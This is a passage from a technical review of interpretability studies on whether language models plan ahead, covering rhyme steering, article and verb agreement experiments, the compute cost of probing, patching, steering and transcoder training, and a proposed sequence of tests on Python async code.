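| Steering when the model chooses the last word | None | Tested with and without |
| Intervention | Difference between averages over 85 lines per rhyme family, times 1.5 | One couplet's rhyme features times −3, another's times 7 |
| First lines | Written by Claude models for ten rhyme families | Written by Qwen3-32B on 43 topics, with no fixed set of rhymes |
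| Prompt | "A rhyming couplet:" and the first line | A request to write only the next line |
| Second lines | 50 random samples per first line | The most likely token at each step |
| Couplets included | All, whether or not they rhyme | Only those that rhymed without steering |
| Rhyme scoring | Lists of words in each family | A pronouncing dictionary |

Deleting the first line probably matters most. Without it, the model must rely on the intermediate words, so even a short phrase such as "in the" before "night" can raise the score. With the first line and the steering, the model can produce the new rhyme whatever the intermediate words are. In the brick couplet, a model steered towards -ain might write "strain" after "enduring every" and "rain" after "enduring sun and". Both endings count as the new rhyme, so the two phrases would score the same on the licensing test, although "sun and"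 clearly leads to "rain".

Ma and Rui's patching results give some support to this explanation, because they suggest that Qwen-3 gets its rhyme information mainly from the cue word. Hanna and Ameisen keep the first line, and with it the cue word. Their intervention changes the rhyme features at the end of that line, and the model can use those features again just before the last word.

A strong cue could hide preparation even though the new rhyme appeared only about 40% of the time, because that average may combine couplets in which steering works very well with couplets in which it hardly works. Suppose that steering puts the best new rhyme 4 points ahead of every other word in four couplets out of ten, and leaves it 4 points behind the top word in the other six. If the steered words add 2 points to the new rhyme's score, the most likely word stays the same in all ten. The test would give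 40% with either set of words and fail to detect the preparation.

Such a mixture is plausible because Hanna and Ameisen's rule for choosing rhyme features misses many of them, so steering may leave much of the old rhyme intact in some couplets. The model would then continue to write words that suit the old rhyme. Maar and colleagues steer with a difference between averages, which doesn't depend on recognising individual features, and their steered rhyme rates were close to the normal ones.

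The choice of rhymes may also contribute. All ten of Maar and colleagues' rhyme families contain many common words, and many of those words end stock phrases, such as "day and night" or "on the wing". Hanna and Ameisen's first lines can end in any word, including "breath", which has few rhymes and so gives a model fewer ways to prepare for one. Differences in scoring make it unwise to compare percentages between the studies, but they probably matter less within each study, because both sides of each comparison use the same rule.

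The set-ups in the table come from the two papers, but two claims are inferences: that stock phrases raise the regeneration scores, and that the cue hides preparation in the licensing test. One problem with the first is that features that seem to prepare phrases such as "in the night" appeared in only a small minority of Qwen3-14B's couplets. If the phrases themselves are that rare, they can't explain a regeneration rate far above chance, and the rhyme must influence the wording in some other way.

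An experiment on one set of lines could decide between these explanations. The experimenter would take steered and unsteered second lines from Qwen3-14B and delete the last word, then the last two, then the last three, and so on. The model would finish each shortened line without seeing the first line. If stock phrases explain the regeneration scores, the model should produce the new rhyme only at chance level once the cut removes the whole phrase. If the model prepares over most of the line, the rhyme should stay above chance even when the cut comes much earlier. Second lines resampled without steering would show how much ordinary variation in wording contributes.

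The experimenter would then repeat each completion with the first line restored and the steering on. Recording probabilities instead of only the most likely word would reveal smaller effects:

gain = ln [P(r | w′, c) / P(r | w, c)]

If the steered words raised the probability of the new rhyme from 2% to 6%, the gain would be ln 3, or about 1.1, but the most likely word might not change. If the gain were positive without the first line and near zero with it, that would confirm that the cue hides the preparation. If the gain were near zero in both cases, the regeneration result would not apply to this model.

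### Choosing "a" before "whale"

Preparation is easier to recognise in grammar than in verse. In an answer such as "a whale", a reader can tell without a separate test that the article suits the noun.

To steer the answers to such questions, Maar and colleagues intervened at the question's last word, the question mark or the token after it. They searched the middle 80% of each model's layers and kept the combination of position and layer that changed the noun most. The last word was usually the best position, though the question mark worked better for Llama and Qwen models on neutral questions. The researchers then counted the answers containing "a" or "an".

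In all 23 models, the articles changed in the expected direction. Steering a question about elephants towards "whale" produced fewer answers with "an" and more with "a", and steering from "whale" to "elephant" did the opposite. The articles also changed on neutral questions.

Another possible explanation is that steering changes the article directly. Maar and colleagues computed the steering vector from questions that lead to "a whale" and questions that lead to "an elephant", so it may contain a preference for "a" as well as information about whales. The model might then choose "whale" partly because "a" rules out "elephant". Separate counts of nouns and articles can't exclude this explanation.

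An experimenter could estimate a general "an"-to-"a" vector from the other noun pairs and subtract it from the elephant-to-whale vector. If the remainder still changed both the article and the noun, the information about the noun would be what changed the article. Hanna and Ameisen's evidence on this point is stronger for Qwen-3, because they changed features for the noun itself.

### "Is 1" and "are 3"

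Maar and colleagues' counting questions for Gemma3-27B test the choice of a verb as well as a number. For example, in the question about seven keys, the answer begins "Now there", and the model has to continue with "are 3". The researchers used 40 questions for each answer, ten of them for testing. Without steering, the model chose the right verb and the right number in at least 97.5% of cases.

They then steered at the question mark towards the other answer:

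| Correct answer | Steered towards | New verb | New number |
|---|---|---|---|
| "are 3" | "is 1" | 9.4% | 9.0% |
| "is 1" | "are 3" | 52.8% | 0.0% |

The paper's column labels, "Answer is 1" and "Answer is 3", are ambiguous, but they must refer to the correct answer rather than the answer steered towards. The accompanying text describes steering as sometimes changing a 3 into a 1, and only the "Answer is 3" column has any changed numbers.

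Steering towards "are 3" is another case where an intermediate word changes without preparing for the intended target. The model wrote "are" more than half the time but never answered "3". The vector may have encoded only that the subject was plural, or pushed the model towards the more common verb.

Steering towards "is 1" changed both words, but rarely. The question about keys again stands out, because 93% of its completions contained "is" and 58% answered "1". If it was one of the ten test questions and each had the same number of completions, it accounts for 9.3 of the 9.4 percentage points for "is". The other nine questions would then have kept "are" almost every time, but still produced about a third of the changed numbers, nearly all of them after "are". In that case, the evidence for a plan that controls both words comes from a single question.

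The number might also have changed only because the verb did. To test this, Maar and colleagues added "is" after "Now there" in the prompt, without steering the model. The model never answered "1", so the steering vector must have done more than change the verb.

Maar and colleagues take this as suggestive evidence that the vector contains the planned answer "1", which the model uses to choose both the verb and the number. The control rules out that the number simply follows from the verb. But the vector could instead contain two separate pieces of information, one that favours a singular verb and one that favours a smaller number. Circuit tracing could help distinguish these possibilities by showing whether the vector affects "is" through features for "1".

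The control also depends on the model. Qwen3-14B and Qwen3-32B often make the number agree with a wrong verb, so in those models "1" could follow from "is" alone, and the same combination under steering would be much weaker evidence of a plan.

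## What each method costs and in what order to use them

Maar and colleagues checked their counting result by typing "is" into a prompt by hand, which takes almost no time or compute. Training the transcoders for a circuit-tracing study can take thousands of GPU-hours. The other methods fall in between, and the methods that need little compute often show whether one that needs more is worth running.

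The table's figures for probing and patching come from Ma and Rui, those for steering from Maar and colleagues, those for using transcoders from Hanna and Ameisen, and those for training transcoders from Ameisen and colleagues.

| Method | Computation | Data | Human work | Access needed | Models studied |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour only | One completion per prompt | Prompts with a known answer | Writing a scoring rule | Text | Any |
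| Probing | One completion per couplet, then a probe for each layer and position | 1,200 couplets | Choosing labels and controls | Reading activations | Up to 70B |
| Patching | 100 second lines per layer and position | 5 pairs of lines | Writing matched pairs | Replacing activations | 14, from 0.6B to 70B |
| Steering | 20,000 second lines per layer and position | 1,050 lines in ten rhyme families | Checking the training lines | Adding to activations | 23, from 1B to 32B |
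| Tests of intermediate words | One new last word per saved line | None beyond the saved lines | Little for rhyme and grammar | As for steering | 23 (regeneration), 5 (licensing) |
| Circuit tracing, existing transcoders | Seconds to a minute or two per graph | Any prompt | Hours per graph | Weights and transcoders | 5, from 0.6B to 14B |
| Training a cross-layer transcoder | About 210 H100-hours (2B) or 3,844 (9B) | 1 to 3 billion tokens | Engineering | Activations from every layer | Estimates for Gemma 2 |

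Outside researchers can't use most of these methods on a model that a company offers only through a text interface. The regeneration test is a partial exception because its unsteered version needs only text, though it gives weaker evidence.

### Counting the runs for one model

For one model, Maar and colleagues' rhyme experiment requires:

- 10 families × 85 training lines = 850 forward passes to compute the vectors, since one pass provides the activations for every layer and both positions
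- 10 families × 20 test lines × 50 samples = 10,000 unsteered second lines
- 20 pairs of families × 20 test lines × 50 samples = 20,000 steered second lines for each combination of layer and position

Most of the computation goes to searching for the best layer and position. Gemma3-27B has 62 layers, so running the full test at the cue word and the newline in every layer would take 62 × 2 × 20,000 = 2.48 million lines. A search with one sample per test line would take only 49,600. The experimenter could then run the full test at the best location, preferably on new first lines to remove the bias from picking the highest of many noisy results.

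Patching at the same 124 locations with Ma and Rui's five pairs and 20 samples per pair takes 62 × 2 × 5 × 20 = 12,400 lines, 0.5% as many as the full steering search.

Even the larger experiment is affordable. In his funding report on Manifund, Jim Maar estimates that the project's compute cost $600 to $800, though he says he no longer remembers exactly. That is an average of $26 to $35 for each of the 23 models in the paper. The original estimate was about $600. The authors kept another $200 to $400 for themselves, which is little for the labour involved, so the total understates what the study would cost with paid staff.

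### Does steering need more data than patching?

Ma and Rui claim that steering needs ten to a hundred times as much data as patching, and this is true of their experiments. Their steering vectors required 1,000 training lines, while their patches required ten, two for each pair.

But much of this difference comes from the design rather than the method. In Maar and colleagues' tests, even a single pair could be enough to steer the most capable Gemma3 models. In the simplest case, steering with a single pair is the same operation as patching. If h is the activation on the original line, h_donor the activation on the donor line and m the multiplier, steering gives

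h′ = h + m (h_donor − h)

With m = 1, this is h_donor, which is what a patch would insert. With m = 1.5, it overshoots h_donor by half the difference. Steering becomes a different method from patching only when the experimenter averages over several lines or applies the vector to a new line.

Averaging over more examples mainly helped the less capable models, so Ma and Rui's claim may well hold for those models. The test of small training sets covered only the Gemma3 family, at the best layer and position for each model.

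Using more test lines also makes the results more precise, as Ma and Rui acknowledge. Their patching result for the newline in layer 33 of Gemma-3-27B has a 95% interval 30 percentage points wide, mostly because the five pairs gave such different rates. Spreading the same 100 completions over 20 pairs, with five samples each, would narrow the interval by roughly a fifth if the new pairs varied as much as the old ones. The only extra work would be writing 15 more pairs.

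### The price of training transcoders

Ameisen and colleagues estimate the cost of cross-layer transcoders for two Gemma 2 models, assuming that the GPUs reach half their maximum speed:

| Model | Features | Training tokens | Operations | H100-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 2 million | 1 billion | 3.8 × 10²⁰ | 210 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 5 million | 3 billion | 6.9 × 10²¹ | 3,844 |

On a single GPU, the smaller run would take nine days and the larger one more than five months. At an assumed price of $3 per H100-hour, the smaller run would cost about $630 and the larger one about $11,500. At that price, training one transcoder for a 2-billion-parameter model would cost about as much as Maar and colleagues' experiments on 23 models.

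The cost rises steeply because each feature in a cross-layer transcoder has a separate decoder vector for every layer it writes to. In a model with L layers, that is about L/2 decoder vectors on average, plus one encoder vector. Training takes about six operations per weight for each token, so if F is the number of features, d the length of the activation vectors and T the number of tokens,

operations ≈ 6 × T × F × d × (1 + L/2)

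For Gemma 2 2B, which has 26 layers and vectors of 2,304 numbers, the formula gives 3.9 × 10²⁰ floating-point operations, close to the published estimate. For Gemma-3-27B, training 5 million features on 3 billion tokens would take about 8,600 H100-hours by the same formula.

Per-layer transcoders need only one decoder vector per feature, so the last factor becomes 2. With the same number of features, training them takes one-seventh of the compute for Gemma 2 2B and one-eleventh for the 9B model. However, cross-layer transcoders need fewer features to reach a given quality. Ameisen and colleagues found that, with the same training compute, cross-layer transcoders did as well as per-layer ones on some measures and better on others. They also expect that researchers who find per-layer transcoders easier to build could get interesting results with them.

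Training the transcoder for Gemma 2 2B would take less than 2% of the operations Google used to train the model itself, which were about 2.4 × 10²² for 2 billion parameters and 2 trillion tokens. Ma and Rui's description of transcoder training as "effectively a second training run" therefore overstates the compute needed for these models. A full steering search of the same model would take about a three-thousandth as many operations as training the transcoder, assuming about a million generated lines at 30 tokens per line, including the prompt. The gap in GPU-hours is smaller because GPUs work less efficiently when they generate text token by token.

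### Using transcoders that already exist

A researcher who can download transcoders avoids the expense of training them. Hanna and Ameisen report that computing a graph takes seconds for the smallest Qwen-3 model and a minute or two for the 14-billion-parameter one. They save time by tracing back only from the 7,500 most influential features. Their experiments can run on a GPU with 40 GB of memory, and on an H200 with 140 GB they take about one GPU-day. They recommend 3 TB of disk space for the models, transcoders, features and graphs.

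Repeating the whole study would probably take more than a day. The three grammar tasks contain 1,229 examples, and there are up to 100 couplets per model. At one minute per graph, the 14-billion-parameter model alone would take about 22 hours, unless the quoted times come from a slower GPU.

Reading the graphs takes much longer than computing them. Even after pruning, a graph often has hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of edges, and Ameisen and colleagues say it takes considerable time and effort to understand. Anthropic's summary for general readers gives an estimate of a few hours for a prompt of only tens of words. The researchers gained satisfying insight from about a quarter of their prompts, so at three hours per graph, they would have spent about twelve hours for each prompt they understood.

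Hanna and Ameisen reduced this work by reading only some graphs and using a rule to find planning features in the rest. The rule makes it possible to test hundreds of examples, but it can miss plans that don't take the form the researchers expected.

### Which models have open transcoders

Researchers have applied transcoder circuits to open models as well as closed ones. Hanna and Ameisen traced circuits in five open Qwen-3 models. Studies by Nainani and colleagues and by Jacopin also used transcoders to examine planning in open models, including Gemma-2-2B. Ma and Rui cite Hanna and Ameisen's paper but wrongly write that researchers have so far applied transcoder circuits only to closed models such as Claude 3.5 Haiku.

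The range of models is a more serious limitation. Hanna and Ameisen had transcoders only for models of up to 14 billion parameters, and they note that a lack of open transcoders for large models holds back this kind of research. The situation has improved for Gemma 3 since December 2025, when Google DeepMind (2025) announced Gemma Scope 2, a set of interpretability tools for the whole family. According to the *Gemma Scope 2 Technical Paper*, it includes sparse autoencoders and transcoders for every layer of the models with 270 million and 1, 4, 12 and 27 billion parameters. Google's download page *gemma scope 2 4b it*, which covers one of the 4-billion-parameter models, also lists cross-layer transcoders.

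The release is particularly useful for the couplet question because it covers both Gemma-3-27B, where patching the newline redirects the rhyme, and Gemma-3-12B, where it doesn't. Researchers could compare the circuits in the two models without training anything. Those who need transcoders for another model family can use a library such as *CLT-Forge* (2026), which supports cross-layer transcoders and attribution graphs, but they still need the compute to train them.

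### An order of tests, worked through on code

The following example applies the methods to code that must call a function defined earlier. In Python, "await" is needed before a call to a function marked "async" but not before a call to an ordinary function. Whether "await" appears therefore depends on the function name that comes after it, much as "an" depends on "accountant".

```
async def fetch_user(id): ...   # asks the server
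def read_user(id): ...          # looks in the cache

async def main():
    # Get user 7 from the server
    user =
```

The model should continue with "await fetch_user(7)". The cue word is "server", the target is "fetch_user" and the only intermediate word is "await". If the comment says "cache", the right continuation is "read_user(7)". In half of the prompts, the experimenter moves "async" to the other function, so "read_user" needs "await" and "fetch_user" doesn't. Otherwise a model could get the right answer by associating servers with "await", without planning which function to call.

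With 50 pairs of functions, two comments and two placements of "async", there are 200 prompts.

**Behaviour.** The experimenter generates one completion for each of 200 prompts and counts how often the model chooses the right function and uses "await" correctly. A program can score the completions, and the test requires no access to activations. It shows whether the model has an ability that needs explaining. If the model always or never writes "await", it has no reliable planning on this task, and most researchers can stop. Those studying how planning develops have reason to continue, because Hanna and Ameisen found partly developed mechanisms in models that often chose the wrong article.

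**Probing.** Next, the experimenter trains a probe on the newline after the comment to predict whether the coming call needs "await". The answer depends on both the comment and the placement of "async", so a linear probe given only one of these would be right half the time. If the probe succeeds on functions left out of its training, that would mean the model has combined the two. This method takes one forward pass per prompt and little training, because a probe with two possible answers needs only about 11,000 weights for Gemma-3-27B, far fewer than one that predicts any token.

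Probing is enough on its own only if the probe succeeds and the question is whether the information is present. The next test is still worth running after a poor probe result, because the probe may have missed a plan and the test takes little effort.

**Patching away from the cue.** The experimenter replaces the newline's activations with those from the same program with "cache" in the comment, leaving the word "server" and both definitions unchanged. A second patch, at "server", checks that the method works. Patching all layers at once for 20 pairs of prompts, with five samples each, takes 200 completions for both positions. Searching layer by layer is worthwhile only at positions where the all-layer patch has an effect, and would take another 6,200 completions per position in a model with 62 layers.

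The equals sign is unsuitable for this test because it is the last token of the prompt, and patching all its layers would just force the first word of the other answer.

If neither patch changes the function, the test is uninformative. If only the patch at "server" changes it, there is no sign of a plan at the newline strong enough to override the cue. Someone looking for a separate planning site can then stop, but someone asking whether the model plans at all should continue with the cue-word patch, since the plan may be at the cue word.

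The patched completions already show whether the intermediate word, "await", changed along with the function. If the model writes "await read_user(7)" when "read_user" is an ordinary function, the patch changed the function but not the word before it. If this is the usual result, there is no backward planning to trace, and the experimenter can stop.

If both words change correctly, the newline may hold a choice of function, or it may hold the function and a separate instruction about "await". A further patch can distinguish these possibilities:

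1. Take the newline activations from a program where "read_user" is an ordinary function and the comment says "cache". This program leads to "read_user(7)".
2. Insert them into a program where "read_user" is marked "async" and the comment says "server". This program leads to "fetch_user(7)".
3. Check whether the model now writes "await read_user(7)".

Neither program alone leads the model to write "await", so if the word appears, the model must have combined the transplanted choice of function with the definitions in the second program. If the model writes "read_user(7)" without "await", the newline probably carried the instruction as well.

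As a last control, the experimenter types "await" into the second program without patching anything. If the model then writes "read_user", the name may follow from "await" alone, as the number sometimes followed from the verb in the larger Qwen3 models. If it still writes "fetch_user", the patch must have influenced the name in some other way. The new patch and the control need about 100 completions each. For most purposes the experimenter can stop here, having tested whether the information is present, whether it causes the target and whether it changes the word before the target.

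This step takes more work in tasks without such strict grammar. For verse, the experimenter would run the regeneration and licensing tests on the saved lines. For longer code, they would run the program to check whether the changed lines still work together.

The last step, circuit tracing, is for researchers who want to know how the model gets from the function to "await". They could choose five prompts where the transplanted choice produced "await" and five where it didn't, and trace that word in each. With existing transcoders, computing the ten graphs takes at most about 20 minutes. Reading them could take 30 hours, and only two or three may yield a satisfying explanation.

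The model probably detects that a function is marked "async" by attending to its definition, but an attribution graph can't show why it attended to that definition instead of the other one. To investigate this, the researchers would have to change features that seem to represent the chosen function and check whether attention and output change as expected. Tracing the function name itself would be less useful, because the graph may show only that the model copied the name from the prompt.

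Researchers can stop when changing the same features alters both "await" and the function name on prompts they didn't use to find those features. They should also stop if error terms dominate the graphs or no feature represents the choice of function. In that case, the patching results are still valid, but the mechanism remains unknown. For a model without open transcoders, repeating the first four steps on a related model that has them is usually a better use of money than training new transcoders for ten prompts.
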